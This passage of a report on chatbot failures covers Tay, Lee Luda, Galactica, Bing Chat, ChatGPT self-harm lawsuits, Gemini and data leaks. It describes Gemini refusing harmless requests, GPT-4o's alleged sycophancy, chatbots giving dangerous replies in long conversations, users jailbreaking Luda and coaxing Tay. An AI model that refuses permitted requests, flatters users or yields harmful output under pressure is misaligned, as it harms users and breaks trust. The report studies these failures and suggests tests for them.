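# Repeated bias, harmful-output and privacy failures in chatbots: testing, release and incident records

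## What counts as a chatbot failure

A chatbot is a computer program that converses with people in ordinary language. Most current chatbots run on a large language model, a system that learns from a very large body of text to predict which words come next and uses those predictions to compose replies. Companies offer chatbots as general assistants, customer-service agents, tutors and companions. Some have failed publicly soon after release. Accounts of these failures usually start with Tay, which Microsoft launched on Twitter on 23 March 2016 and shut down in less than 24 hours. Oh (2025), in *Navigating Gendered Anthropomorphism in AI Ethics*, describes Tay's messages as racist, misogynistic and anti-Semitic.

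A failure is behaviour by a deployed chatbot that harms people, or could harm them, through bias, harmful output or loss of privacy. A chatbot is deployed when real users have it, so a harmful answer that a tester sees before release is a useful finding rather than a failure. Behaviour that could harm people counts as a failure even if nobody has been harmed yet.

### The parts of a chatbot product

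The model is only one part of a chatbot, and a failure can start in any part.

The first piece is the training data, the text, often billions of sentences, that the developer gathers and fits the model to. If the text expresses contempt for a group, the model can reproduce it. *KoSBi* (2023), a Korean dataset for reducing social bias in language models, starts from this problem. The model can also reproduce personal details. An entry on the *Chatbots* page of the AI Incident Database (AIID), a public record that human editors review, concerns GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model that reportedly reproduced personal data from its training text.

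Post-training follows that first, general stage of training and shapes how the model answers, for example by rewarding replies that human raters prefer. If a developer rewards warmth too heavily, the chatbot may agree with users when it should contradict them.

The operator then writes a system prompt, which gives the model standing instructions before any user's message, such as to act as a bank's assistant, keep answers short and decline medical questions. One careless line there affects every conversation, even though the model itself hasn't changed. Many products also fetch outside material, such as web pages, company documents or the user's own email, and give it to the model as it writes a reply. Text from a hateful page or another customer's record can get into an answer this way even when the training data were clean.

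Filters are separate programs that check the messages going into the model and the replies coming out. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) describes providers running quick classifiers during the conversation and slower, more thorough ones afterwards on whatever the quick ones flagged. A filter can miss abuse, or it can introduce a small bias of its own by blocking every harmless mention of a minority.

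The last part is the website or app, with its accounts, stored histories and share buttons. The AI Incident Database has an entry for more than 100,000 conversations that reportedly became public because search engines had indexed the pages behind users' share links. Testing the model alone would not reveal this problem, since every reply in those conversations may have been faultless. It would also miss a bad system prompt, a poisoned web page or a leaky filter.

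For the same reason, "launch" has to include later changes to the product as well as its first release. An operator can reword the system prompt, put a newer model behind the same name or connect a new source of documents without telling anyone. The earlier test results then describe a version that people are no longer using. Filter lists can change this way too. The head of the Korean company whose chatbot is the main example below told reporters that staff kept adding missed keywords while the service was running, according to Asia Economy, a Korean newspaper.

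### Bias, harmful output and privacy failure

Bias is systematically worse or distorted treatment of people or subjects because of group membership. One curt answer to a disabled user is little evidence of bias, but a chatbot that is contemptuous whenever disability comes up and civil about everyone else is biased. Biased answers need not be rude. If people who write in a minority dialect get less detailed advice, each answer may look fine alone, and only a comparison with the answers other people get will show the difference.

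Harmful output is text or images that are abusive, dangerous or illegal, or that encourage someone to do harm. A single answer is enough to count as a failure. Harmful output overlaps with bias in hate speech, which *KoSBi*, repeating a common definition, describes as abuse aimed at a protected group or at people for belonging to it. A slur against lesbians is harmful output by itself, and it is also evidence of bias if the chatbot answers the same question about other groups politely.

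In a privacy failure, a company or its product collects, uses or shows personal data in a way the person did not agree to or expect. This can happen long before anyone types a message, and even if the chatbot never gives a bad reply.

Whether a factual error counts as one of these failures depends on its effect. A chatbot that misdates a battle is wrong, but the error involves no group, victim or private record. *A Medical Ethics Framework for Conversational Artificial Intelligence* similarly separates technical error from other risks of health chatbots, with discrimination and stereotyping in one class and privacy in another. In practice, these categories can overlap. The AI Incident Database includes a teenage hiker in British Columbia who needed a helicopter rescue after reportedly following directions from the chatbot Claude, and a complaint under European privacy law over alleged factual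 errors by ChatGPT. Directions that endanger whoever follows them are harmful output, even when they result from a simple factual error. A falsehood about an identifiable person may be a privacy failure, and errors that fall mostly on one group are bias.

Misuse by the user and failure of the product are judged separately, and one conversation can involve both. A reporter at the Cody Enterprise, an American newspaper, used AI to invent quotations and resigned after another journalist found out. This was misuse rather than product failure, because the product is meant to write plausible sentences on request and the reporter was responsible for the deception. A harder case is that of a 16-year-old who stabbed three pupils at a Finnish school in May 2025. A manifesto attributed to him claimed that he had used ChatGPT in planning the attack. He is responsible for the crime, but if the replies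 gave real help with the planning, they were dangerous text and the product failed as well.

### Lee Luda

The Korean chatbot Lee Luda (also written Iruda) failed in all three ways. Scatter Lab, a Seoul startup, released it on Facebook Messenger on 23 December 2020 as a companion chatbot with the persona of a 20-year-old female student. More than 750,000 people talked to it before the company suspended it on 11 January 2021.

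Users had been posting screenshots of Iruda's replies. Asked about lesbians, the chatbot used the words "disgusting" and "creepy". It answered a question about Black people with "They look creepy" and one about being disabled with "They inevitably have to die", as Buaeri reported in *AI 'Iruda' Service Temporarily Suspended*. It also called subway seats reserved for pregnant women "disgusting". In another exchange it said the people behind the #MeToo movement were "just ignorant", according to Free Malaysia Today's *S. Korean chatbot taken down because it ‘despised’ gays* (2021). These replies are clearly harmful output. They are weaker evidence of bias, since people post the shocking screenshots, but the chatbot expressed contempt for several different minorities in reply to questions that contained none, which strongly suggests bias.

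South Korea's privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, found that Scatter Lab had trained its chatbot Luda on about 9.4 billion messages that some 600,000 people had exchanged on KakaoTalk, the country's main messaging app. The company then built a database of 100 million messages by women in their twenties, and Luda answered by picking one of them. The Future of Privacy Forum, a data-protection think tank, gives these figures in *The First Case Where the Personal Information Protection Act was Applied*, its account of the regulator's decision.

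Luda therefore replied with sentences that people had once typed privately to someone else, whereas current chatbots compose their own. The original conversation may have been about something else, and a reply like "I really hate them" is harmless if it refers to mushrooms. Some of the bigotry may therefore have come from matching old sentences to new questions. That cannot account for all of it, because Luda also used a racial slur for Black people, as The Next Web reported in *Chatbot shut down after saying it ‘really hates lesbians’* (2021). Nobody outside Scatter Lab can tell how much abuse the stored chats contained, because the company never disclosed it, as Oh points out. Unlike Tay, Luda did not learn from conversations after its release, so Oh also rules out the popular explanation that trolls had taught it hateful replies.

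The messages came from two other Scatter Lab apps, Text At and Science of Love. Science of Love users uploaded their chats with a romantic interest and paid about $4.50 for an estimate of whether the feeling was mutual. Each chat involved two people, but as Oh notes, only the one who uploaded it had agreed to anything. The other person had no way of knowing about the upload. Luda then showed strangers real names, bank accounts, and addresses, including apartment numbers. Separately, Scatter Lab shared AI models on GitHub, a public code-sharing site, from October 2019 to January 2021, along with 1,431 KakaoTalk messages containing 22 first names and 34 locations.

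When the company suspended the service, it said it had already removed names, phone numbers and addresses, and that its use of the chats fell within a privacy policy its customers had accepted. The commission rejected both claims on 28 April 2021. It found no effort to delete or encrypt such details in the training data. The policy had mentioned "new service development", but the commission held that users logging in to a dating-advice app could not have foreseen from those words that a chatbot would repeat their messages. It found eight violations of the Personal Information Protection Act. Jo lists others in *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Developer Fined 103.3 Million Won for 'KakaoTalk Conversation Theft'*: collecting data on children under 14 without their guardians' consent, processing information about people's sex lives without separate consent, and keeping the data of members who had left.

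The penalty was 103.3 million won, then about $92,900, or roughly 172 won for each person whose messages the company had used. The eight violations the commission found all concerned personal data, so no part of the penalty was for the remarks about minorities. The commission's chairman said that even the experts had disagreed about the case. In June 2025 a Seoul court took the same view of consent as the commission. It rejected the company's arguments that the data were sufficiently pseudonymised and that training a chatbot was exempt as "scientific research", and it awarded users who had sued up to 400,000 won each, according to Hogan Lovells' *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab*. Scatter Lab appealed.

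Four days after the suspension, Scatter Lab promised to discard Luda's database and learning algorithms, The Korea Times reported in *AI developer to discard data used in controversial 'female' chatbot* (2021). A new version opened on 27 October 2022. It used a generative model to write replies, so that it could not repeat a stored human sentence whole. The company also pseudonymised personal information in the training data and added a program to detect abusive users, who faced penalties. Lee, in *Controversial AI 'Iruda' on Discriminatory Remarks... Returns After Receiving Better Training*, reports that in a roughly three-week trial before the official launch, the company judged 99.56% of a random sample of replies safe, against a target of 99%.

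The company measured this by its own standard. At 0.44%, about one reply in 227 is unsafe, so a user who received 300 replies in a day would on average see at least one. Scatter Lab's later platform, Zeta, where users aged 14 and over can chat with invented characters, also drew criticism. In Asia Economy's review, *Mainly Used by Teens and Young Adults*, a journalist found profanity "rampant". Although this is only one reviewer's impression, it concerns the same company and a young audience.

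### An abusive answer that a user worked to obtain

When a user coaxes a chatbot into a slur and posts the screenshot, companies tend to regard this as the user's doing. Some researchers have explained Luda's suspension in the same way. *RICoTA* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) attributes the suspension to problematic answers that users had provoked by "taming" the chatbot or by jailbreaking it, which means writing prompts intended to get around its limits.

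The argument for discounting harmful answers that users deliberately provoke has some merit. Users of male-dominated forums circulated guides to making the chatbot Luda respond to sexual commands. A person who types a slur and asks a chatbot to repeat it has, in effect, written the slur. Counting every extracted answer equally would also make a chatbot's record depend on how persistent its testers are.

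Provocation explains only part of what happened with Luda. *Evaluating How Users Game and Display Conversation with Human-Like Agents* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2022) examined 639 Luda conversations that users had posted on a fan forum in the first eight days of January 2021, and sorted them by the user's apparent aim. In 126, the user was testing the chatbot with hate speech, harassment or controversial social issues. In 314, or 49%, the user was not testing anything. Some conversations turned hateful or controversial because Luda raised the subject, and the astonished users said so when they posted. Sometimes an everyday request, such as an address for ordering chicken, brought back what looked like somebody's private information. The study gives no count of these cases, and the 49% is a share of posted conversations, not of abusive replies. The study therefore shows that some of the abuse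 was unprovoked, but not how much.

User intent is also a poor test of what counts as a failure, because it is hard to determine. The three people who labelled the purpose of those conversations had both the screenshot and the user's own title for it, and their agreement was 0.604 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. When Choi and colleagues gave 609 of the conversations to GPT-4, an OpenAI model, its answer matched the human label 38% of the time, and it tended to classify conversations as tests when they were not. A company that excused every provoked answer would be relying on a distinction it could not reliably make. The people a slur insults are also seldom the users who prompted the chatbot to produce it.

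A case is mostly misuse if the chatbot only echoed the user's abuse, but the product failed if the user raised a topic and the chatbot responded with contempt, even if the user was hoping for it. Luda's remarks about lesbians and Black people were product failures. Its sexual replies lie in between. Users worked to get them, but the company's chief executive, Kim Jong-yoon, called such behaviour "fully expected" and said that keywords could not block all of it, according to Asia Economy. An attack that the developer predicts is part of the conditions of use, so the product has to withstand it reasonably well. The record should still include the user's effort, because it indicates how likely an ordinary person is to get the same answer.

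### Incidents, near misses and reports

An incident is an event in which someone alleges that an AI system caused harm or nearly did, although some official bodies count only harm that has occurred. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, because of luck or quick action. For example, an update might make a chatbot recommend ten times the right dose of a drug, and an employee might notice before any patient sees the error. A report is a single article or submission about an incident, and one incident may have many reports.

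The AI Incident Database treats Luda as a single incident, number 106, with 13 reports attached. One of them, Yonhap's *Developer of AI chatbot service fined for massive personal data breach* (2021), covers the regulator's penalty for a privacy failure. But the entry's title, *Korean Chatbot Luda Made Offensive Remarks towards Minority Groups*, and its description mention only the remarks, and an automatic classifier has labelled the incident "exposure to toxic content". A reader who searched for privacy failures by category would therefore not find Luda.

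## Why chatbots produce biased and harmful output after launch

Anyone preparing a release needs to know why chatbots fail, because a test finds a fault only if it recreates the conditions that trigger it. A label such as "exposure to toxic content" describes the output, not its cause. The best-known output failures since 2016 have four main causes. Microsoft's Tay copied hostile users. Meta released two models whose training had left faults that researchers already knew about. Bing Chat, and later ChatGPT, behaved worse as conversations grew longer. Google corrected an old bias in its image generator so broadly that it introduced a new one.

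Only the companies hold the full logs, and they have reputations to protect and, increasingly, lawsuits to defend against. Their explanations are most credible when the companies admit something damaging or when outsiders saw the same thing.

### Copying hostile users: Tay

Microsoft built Tay to entertain Americans aged 18 to 24. Microsoft's earlier chatbot, XiaoIce, had about 40 million users in China, and the company wondered whether a similar chatbot would work in "a radically different cultural environment", as it wrote in its apology, *Learning from Tay’s introduction* (2016).

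Tay's design let the people who wrote to it partly shape its behaviour. Fortune (2016) reported on launch day that the chatbot recorded its conversations so that it could adapt its speech to particular people, and that Microsoft expected more conversation to make it smarter. Anyone on Twitter could address Tay, and it replied in public. Hostile users could get it to repeat their own abusive sentences, or send it so much abuse that it started composing similar sentences, which might then reach people who had written nothing offensive. Within hours the account began repeating what users wrote and went on to generate racially charged conversations of its own, according to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*.

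Tay had tweeted more than 96,000 times before Microsoft suspended the account, according to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*. MIT Technology Review, in a passage that the blogger Hasnain reproduces, reports that Tay was online for 16 hours. That averages about 100 tweets a minute, far too many for staff to read before they appeared, so the only real protection was whatever Microsoft had built in beforehand.

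Microsoft said it had installed filters, run extensive studies with varied groups of users and stress-tested the chatbot under different conditions. It said it had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had made "a critical oversight" about this coordinated attack, which exploited a vulnerability in the chatbot. The company did not describe the vulnerability.

The stated purpose of the stress tests, "to make interacting with Tay a positive experience", may explain the gap. People who volunteer for a user study have little reason to organise against the product. A few testers told to extract slurs would probably have found the parroting quickly, but they would have had more trouble imitating a crowd of strangers retraining the chatbot together. Microsoft did not say how many abusive tweets were repetitions and how many were Tay's own, so it is hard to tell how much of the damage such testing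 would have prevented.

Santa Clara University recounts that some press coverage called XiaoIce the "nicer" or "kinder" chatbot. That suggests the audience mattered as well as the program, although the two chatbots also differed in language and platform. Even so, a chatbot's good record with one audience is weak evidence of how it will behave with another.

Microsoft took Tay offline and said it would bring the chatbot back only once it could better anticipate malicious intent. Most later chatbots do not learn from live public conversation, the feature that had made the attack on Tay possible. A user can still get such a chatbot to produce biased or harmful output within one conversation, but the next user starts with the original model.

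### Releasing a model with known faults: Galactica and BlenderBot 3

Galactica failed without any coordinated attack. Meta announced this language model for science in mid-November 2022 and paused the public demo on 17 November, within three days. Meta had trained it on 48 million examples of scientific articles, websites, textbooks, lecture notes and encyclopedias, according to a report on Slashdot. Experts still found the output biased and false, according to Computing's *Meta pulls Galactica language model three days after launch*, even though such training material should contain fewer slurs and crank theories than the open web.

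A chatbot trained on good text can still produce bad output because it learns to predict likely words, whether or not they are true. The ADM+S Centre, an Australian research centre that studies automated decision-making, calls this a word-guessing game. A reference with a plausible author, journal and year scores well even if the paper doesn't exist. If a user requests an encyclopedia article about something untrue, the chatbot will most likely treat it as true and write in a calm, scholarly tone. Cleaner training text improves the writing but does not make it more accurate.

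The evidence for false output is stronger than the evidence for bias. Vice placed Galactica among Meta's "horrifyingly biased" systems, but Galactica avoided the descent into racism common in public chatbots, according to *Meta Halts Academic Paper Generator AI Demo After 3 Days* (2022).

Meta had good reason to expect these failures, since the Slashdot report cites a large body of research on the tendency of language models to reproduce prejudice and assert falsehoods as facts. After the withdrawal, Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, blamed the users, complaining that it was no longer possible to "have some fun by casually misusing it". He was partly right, since some of the people who tried the demo were plainly trying to make it produce embarrassing output. But Meta had promoted Galactica as a shortcut for researchers and students, and LeCun had promised papers with "relevant references,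 formulas, and everything". A student who asked for a paper and got invented references was using the product as advertised. Meta AI (2022) was more modest in the model's documentation, which named researchers who study language models as the main intended users.

Meta responded by closing the public demo while keeping the models available to researchers. This limited who would encounter the faults but did not fix them. That is a reasonable outcome for a research model, and Meta could have limited access to researchers from the start.

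Meta released a demo of BlenderBot 3, a general conversational chatbot, in August 2022. It made "offensive and untrue" statements, according to Vice, but Meta left the demo running. Meta had built the largest version on OPT-175B, a language model whose own researchers had admitted in writing, before the chatbot's release, that it had a "high propensity" for racism and bias.

Developers often defend public demos by saying that laboratory testing cannot find every fault. That argument can justify exposing the public to undiscovered faults, but not to a fault the developer has already recorded, unless the developer first limits who can use the product or adds a safeguard against that fault.

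### Behaviour that changes in long conversations: Bing Chat

Bing Chat's problems seem to have been new to its developer. Microsoft opened the chatbot, which ran on an OpenAI model and was part of the Bing search engine, to a limited group on 7 February 2023. Researchers and journalists soon got it to become "emotional", reveal internal information or lose track of the conversation, according to OnMSFT's *Microsoft caps Bing Chats at 50 per day and 5 per session* (2023).

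Microsoft gave an explanation after a week, in a post called *The new Bing & Edge*. It said that in sessions of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into replies outside its "designed tone". TechRadar's *Microsoft admits long conversations with Bing’s ChatGPT mode can send it haywire* called this a very diplomatic description. Microsoft attributed the problems to very long sessions, which could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and to the model sometimes reflecting the user's tone.

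Both fit the way a language model handles conversation. The model has no memory of a chat apart from the transcript. At every turn, the program gives it the operator's instructions (the system prompt), the earlier questions and replies, and the new question, and the model continues that text. The operator's instructions may make up most of the text at the first turn, but by the twentieth the user's words and the model's own replies can far outweigh them. A petulant reply at turn eight is part of the text at turn nine and makes another petulant reply more likely. Bing's model could pick up a user's hostility only within a single chat, whereas Tay could pass it on to everyone.

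Microsoft told users that most of them would not run into the problem, which could start at 15 questions. In a second post, *The new Bing & Edge*, it reported that about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. Even if that count includes Bing's replies, those conversations had at least 25 questions. So at least about 1% of conversations, or 10,000 in every million, were long enough for the problem to occur.

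On 17 February, ten days after opening the preview, Microsoft limited users to 50 turns per day and five per session, with each turn consisting of one question and one reply. After five turns, the user had to clear the transcript and start again. This kept sessions too short for the model to drift far from its instructions. Users disliked the limit. Microsoft soon raised it to six turns and added a visible counter and a choice of tones, according to its release notes. By 1 June, according to Windows Central's *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30*, Microsoft had raised the limit to 30 turns, twice the session length at which it had first reported problems.

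Before release, Microsoft overlooked a kind of test that it could have run, in which testers talk to the chatbot for two hours, as some early users did. In a document from April 2023, Microsoft (2023) described using state-of-the-art methods to identify, measure and reduce harms before release. Yet when it raised the limit to six, the company had earlier explained that long, intricate sessions were "not something we would typically find with internal testing". Both statements can be true if the tests consisted mainly of single questions and short exchanges.

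### Long conversations and the self-harm lawsuits

Two and a half years later, OpenAI acknowledged a more dangerous form of the same weakness in ChatGPT. On 26 August 2025 it published *Helping people when they need it most*, about users in acute distress. In a passage quoted by Ars Technica (*After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is "helping people when they need it most"*), OpenAI wrote that as a conversation grows, "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". ChatGPT might correctly give a suicide hotline number when someone first mentions suicide but, after many more messages, eventually give an answer that breaks its own rules.

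On the same day, the family of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI. They allege that its systems detected how serious his conversations had become but did not end them, Fortune (2025) reported. They also allege that ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, six times as often as he did.

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. According to Claims Journal (2025), the company argued in its court filing that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had shown serious risk factors for years before using it. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI added that the family's complaint quoted the chats selectively.

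The two sets of numbers do not contradict each other, because a chatbot whose safeguards weaken over time could refer someone to help a hundred times and still give a dangerous answer later. Checking for this requires the order of the messages, which totals do not show. The full transcripts might show it, but OpenAI submitted them to the court under seal, and the family has since chosen to keep only part of them sealed. Even a clear pattern of decline would establish only that the product failed. It would be harder to establish that the failure caused the death.

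Seven more suits followed in November 2025, on behalf of six adults and a teenager, four of whom had died by suicide. Fortune (2025) reported that the plaintiffs allege OpenAI released its GPT-4o model too early, despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic, meaning too ready to agree with and flatter the user. If they are right, part of the cause was a release with a known fault, as at Meta. The two causes can also reinforce each other, because a model that tends to agree has more chances to do so in a longer conversation.

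Before OpenAI faced such a suit, Megan Garcia had sued Character.AI, whose chatbots play invented characters, over the death of her teenage son. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* reports that the judge let most of her claims proceed and declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. The judge did not rule on what the chatbot had done, because at that stage a judge assumes the allegations are true and decides only whether the law would then offer a remedy. *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026) reports that Character.AI has since settled, so the facts were not tried in court.

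A San Francisco judge brought the California cases against OpenAI together at the end of January 2026. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counts 13 cases, while National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) counts 12. Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports that by 1 December there were 33, all before Judge Ethan Schulman. Whether ChatGPT is a product or a service was still an open question, and a central one. OpenAI argues that it is a service, which would spare the company the stricter rules of product liability. The families argue that design choices, such as putting emotional intimacy ahead of safety, are defects in a product.

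In a related case in April 2026, a federal judge refused to halt a suit about a man who killed his mother and then himself, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). The same month, families of people killed or injured in a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, sued OpenAI, alleging that it had flagged the shooter's account for planning gun violence but did not alert the authorities, Michigan Public (2026) reported. If this is true, the company failed to respond properly to a warning, whatever caused the chatbot's replies.

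On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of eight states, including Arizona, Iowa and Nebraska, also sued OpenAI. They allege that the company made unfounded safety claims, tested its models too little and used sycophancy to make users dependent (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). None of the lawsuit totals measures how often ChatGPT fails. The eight state suits share lawyers and long identical passages, so they should count as one argument made in eight courts. The growing number of private suits depends on how many families find a lawyer, and OpenAI noted early in 2026 that the plaintiffs' lawyers had already announced a batch of new cases.

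### What OpenAI changed

Weeks before the Raine suit, OpenAI had admitted that GPT-4o sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency, and it had started reminding people to take breaks during long sessions. A reminder is much weaker than Microsoft's limit on turns, because the user can ignore it and continue the same conversation with its transcript intact. In *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone*, published after the suit, the company announced parental controls and a system that would send sensitive conversations to reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer.

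In October 2025, OpenAI reported that more than 170 mental health experts had helped it improve ChatGPT's new default model. The model gave 65 to 80% fewer answers that fell short of the company's standards, according to *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The company also said the model was more than 95% reliable in long, difficult conversations, The Decoder reported.

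On 14 May 2026, OpenAI announced a further update in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations*. OpenAI said it had trained the model to notice warning signs that build up gradually. It also introduced "safety summaries", short notes that a separate model writes about earlier signs of danger and that ChatGPT can use in a later conversation. Clearing the transcript, the fix used for Bing, would not help with a risk spread over several chats because it would also erase the warning signs. In long single conversations, safe responses improved by 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 16% in cases of harm to others.

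OpenAI gave no starting level for those gains. A 50% improvement might mean a rise from 40% safe responses to 60%, or from 60% to 90%, and the first would still leave four in ten responses unsafe. The figure cannot come from the same test as the one in October, because a score above 95% cannot rise by half, so the May test must have used harder conversations or a stricter standard. "95% reliable" therefore described results on one set of test conversations, and the May test showed much more room for improvement.

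Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died by suicide in April 2026, between the two updates. According to Focal News, his father alleges that ChatGPT had taken on the role of a philosophy mentor, brought up dark existential ideas unprompted, and neither ended the conversation nor alerted anyone when the boy expressed suicidal thoughts. If a court accepts this account, the fault persisted after the October update. That would be consistent with OpenAI's figures, since a 65 to 80% reduction leaves 20 to 35% of the bad answers.

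Outside researchers have also neglected long conversations. A 2025 study on how chatbots answer questions about suicide listed the lack of any "multiturn interaction" among its limitations, Fortune (2025) reported. A chatbot could do well in such a study and still have the weakness OpenAI described.

### A correction for bias applied too widely: Gemini

A single ordinary request was enough to trigger Google's failure with images of people. The company added an image generator to its Gemini chatbot at the start of February 2024. Gizmodo (2024) reported that about three weeks later users were sharing pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and complaining that Gemini refused to draw white people. Google switched off images of people on 22 February, according to Android Central's *Google explains what went wrong with Gemini's AI image generation*.

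The next day Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president at Google, published an explanation titled *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024). He wrote that Google had tuned the product to show a range of people because it had users all over the world, and someone who requests a picture of football players probably does not want every player to be of one ethnicity. He said the tuning did not allow for requests in which a range is plainly wrong because the user has named a particular kind of person or a historical setting. He added that, separately, the model had become far more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless requests that it wrongly treated as sensitive.

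Together these faults explain what users saw. A request for a Viking produced the variety of people meant for images of football players, and a request that mentioned white people could trigger the excessive caution. Both results were biased, although the tuning was meant to reduce bias. Some critics suspected that Google had meant to exclude white people. Raghavan denied it, and his explanation makes the denial plausible, since a company with that aim would have had no reason to want Third Reich soldiers drawn as Black. He did not explain why the caution grew "over time", or whether it grew before or after the launch.

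Google knew about the original bias and had prepared for it, but it missed a side effect of its correction that was easy to test for. Such a test needs requests where the correction should apply and others where it should not. Raghavan's examples of requests that deserve a literal answer, such as "a white veterinarian with a dog", could have been used as test prompts for the second group. OpenAI did something similar in May 2026, when it checked whether its safety summaries made everyday chats worse and found no meaningful difference in users' preferences.

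Google promised to test the feature extensively before turning it back on. Raghavan also warned that he could not promise an end to embarrassing or offensive results.

### Which causes recur

Long conversations are the most persistent cause. The problem appeared at Microsoft in 2023 and at OpenAI in 2025, and the lawsuits allege that it was still causing harm in 2026. OpenAI said in May that recognizing slowly emerging risk was "a difficult, long-term challenge". The problem is hard to remove because the model works by continuing whatever text the conversation has built up. Products that people use for company or comfort also lead to the longest conversations.

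Companies have probably also continued to release models with known faults, though the recent evidence is weaker. Meta's researchers had described OPT-175B's bias in print. The claim that OpenAI ignored internal warnings about GPT-4o is still unproven, although the company withdrew an update in 2025 that had made the model overly flattering.

Tay's exact failure has largely disappeared because developers stopped building chatbots that the public can retrain while they are running. Chatbots still copy hostile text, however. In July 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, echoed extremist posts from the social network X.

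Overcorrection on the scale of Gemini's seems to have faded, but this is the least certain of the four judgments. Gemini's mistakes were pictures that anyone could recognise as wrong and share. People are less likely to notice or share it when a chatbot refuses one group's harmless questions slightly more often.

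## How chatbots expose private data, and the checks for each route

Tay, Galactica, Bing Chat and Gemini all failed in the text or images they produced. Private data mostly leaks through other parts of the product, such as stored chat histories, the share button and advertising code. Finding these faults takes ordinary security testing, much of which is quick and cheap.

### Software faults

On 20 March 2023, some ChatGPT users saw the titles of strangers' conversations in their own chat history, and OpenAI took the service offline. According to OpenAI's *March 20 ChatGPT outage*, the fault was in redis-py, an open-source program that fetched user data from a fast temporary store. Requests shared a pool of connections, and each connection returned replies in the order the requests were sent. If the server cancelled a request after sending it but before collecting the reply, the reply went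 to the next request on the same connection. Usually this caused an error, but if the leftover data matched the type the next request expected, the site displayed it as the user's own.

Cancellations jumped at 1 a.m. Pacific time that day, after OpenAI changed its server. Over the next nine hours, the bug may have exposed the names, email addresses, payment addresses and partial card details of 1.2% of active paying subscribers. OpenAI believed that very few people's data had reached a stranger, because the stranger would have had to open a misdirected email or a particular account page during those hours. OpenAI's estimate is plausible, but the company was assessing its own breach.

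A tester with one account would never see this fault, because it occurs only when two people are using the site and a request is cancelled. To find it, testers can fill many accounts with distinctive invented data, run them at the same time, cancel requests at random and look for any account that receives another's data. OpenAI later added a simpler safeguard that checks whether data from the store belongs to the person requesting it. With that check, the bug would have caused errors without leaking data.

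InternetUA's *ChatGPT міг злити приватні чати через одне посилання* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, describes a different fault in ChatGPT. If a logged-in user opened a shared conversation that an attacker had prepared, the attacker's code could run in the user's browser and copy the user's private chats. Security researchers at Parameter Labs reported the flaw on 18 October 2026. OpenAI rated it critical three days later, fixed it by 26 October and paid the researchers $5,000. They had used only their own test accounts, so their work harmed nobody, but someone else could have found the flaw earlier.

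Before release, a company can guard against this kind of fault by treating every shared conversation as if it contained malicious code. Testers put harmless code in one, open it from a second account and confirm that the code does not run. They need to run this test for every kind of content a conversation can display, and again whenever the site adopts a new outside component.

### Sharing features that users misread

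In the summer of 2025, conversations from three large chatbots became public even though the software worked as designed. ChatGPT's share window had an option to make a conversation "discoverable", which let search engines list it. Some people who ticked it seem to have thought they were only sending a link to a friend. Reporters found the conversations through Google at the end of July, and OpenAI withdrew the option.

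About three weeks later, Nolan (2025) reported in *Thousands of private user conversations with Elon Musk’s Grok AI chatbot* that search engines had indexed more than 370,000 Grok conversations, including medical and psychological questions. Grok's share button created a web page for each conversation a user shared, and search engines could find these pages. Meta's AI app, launched that spring, included a public feed of users' conversations. By June people were posting about their medical and legal troubles there, apparently without realising that strangers could read the posts.

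The Grok figure counts web pages, and some users surely meant to publish theirs, so it overstates the number of mistakes. Even if only one in a hundred pages came from a user who misunderstood the button, that would be 3,700 conversations.

To test the sharing feature, a company can ask a dozen people who have never seen the product to share a conversation, then ask each of them who can now read it. If a fifth of all users misread the button, there is about a 93% chance (1 − 0.8^12) that at least one of the dozen will, so even this small test would probably reveal the problem. A developer can also check in a minute whether the shared page has the standard instruction that tells search engines not to list it. This instruction only keeps the page out of search results, and anyone with the link can still read it.

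### Storage left open

Chatbot companies usually keep conversations in databases and file stores rented from cloud providers. One wrong setting can let anyone on the internet read the conversations. In January 2025, the security company Wiz found an open database belonging to the Chinese chatbot developer DeepSeek, with more than a million log entries that included users' chats. DeepSeek closed the database after Wiz reported it.

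In October 2026, 302.ai, which offers many companies' models through one service, exposed millions of files. *Security breach at AI aggregator exposes over 18 million files* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported an unprotected database. *302.ai Data Leak Exposes Private Chats and 17.6M Files* (Abdullahi, 2026) gave the slightly lower figure and noted that the files included private chats and business documents.

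An independent researcher who goes by Harry could read 300 million messages from more than 25 million users of the phone app Chat & Ask AI, according to 404 Media's *Massive AI Chat App Leaked Millions of Users Private Conversations*. People had asked the app how to kill themselves painlessly and how to make methamphetamine. The developer, Codeway, had misconfigured Firebase, a Google service that stores data for apps, and the same mistake exposed users of its other apps. Malwarebytes' *AI chat app leak exposes 300 million messages* (2026) calls the error well known and preventable.

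According to 404 Media, Firebase by default lets anyone easily become an "authenticated" user, and this was enough to reach the app's stored data. A tester who only confirmed that people without an account were locked out could therefore have judged the app safe. The check needs two attempts from outside the company's network, one with no login and one with a new, ordinary account that tries to open another test user's files.

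### Trackers on chatbot websites

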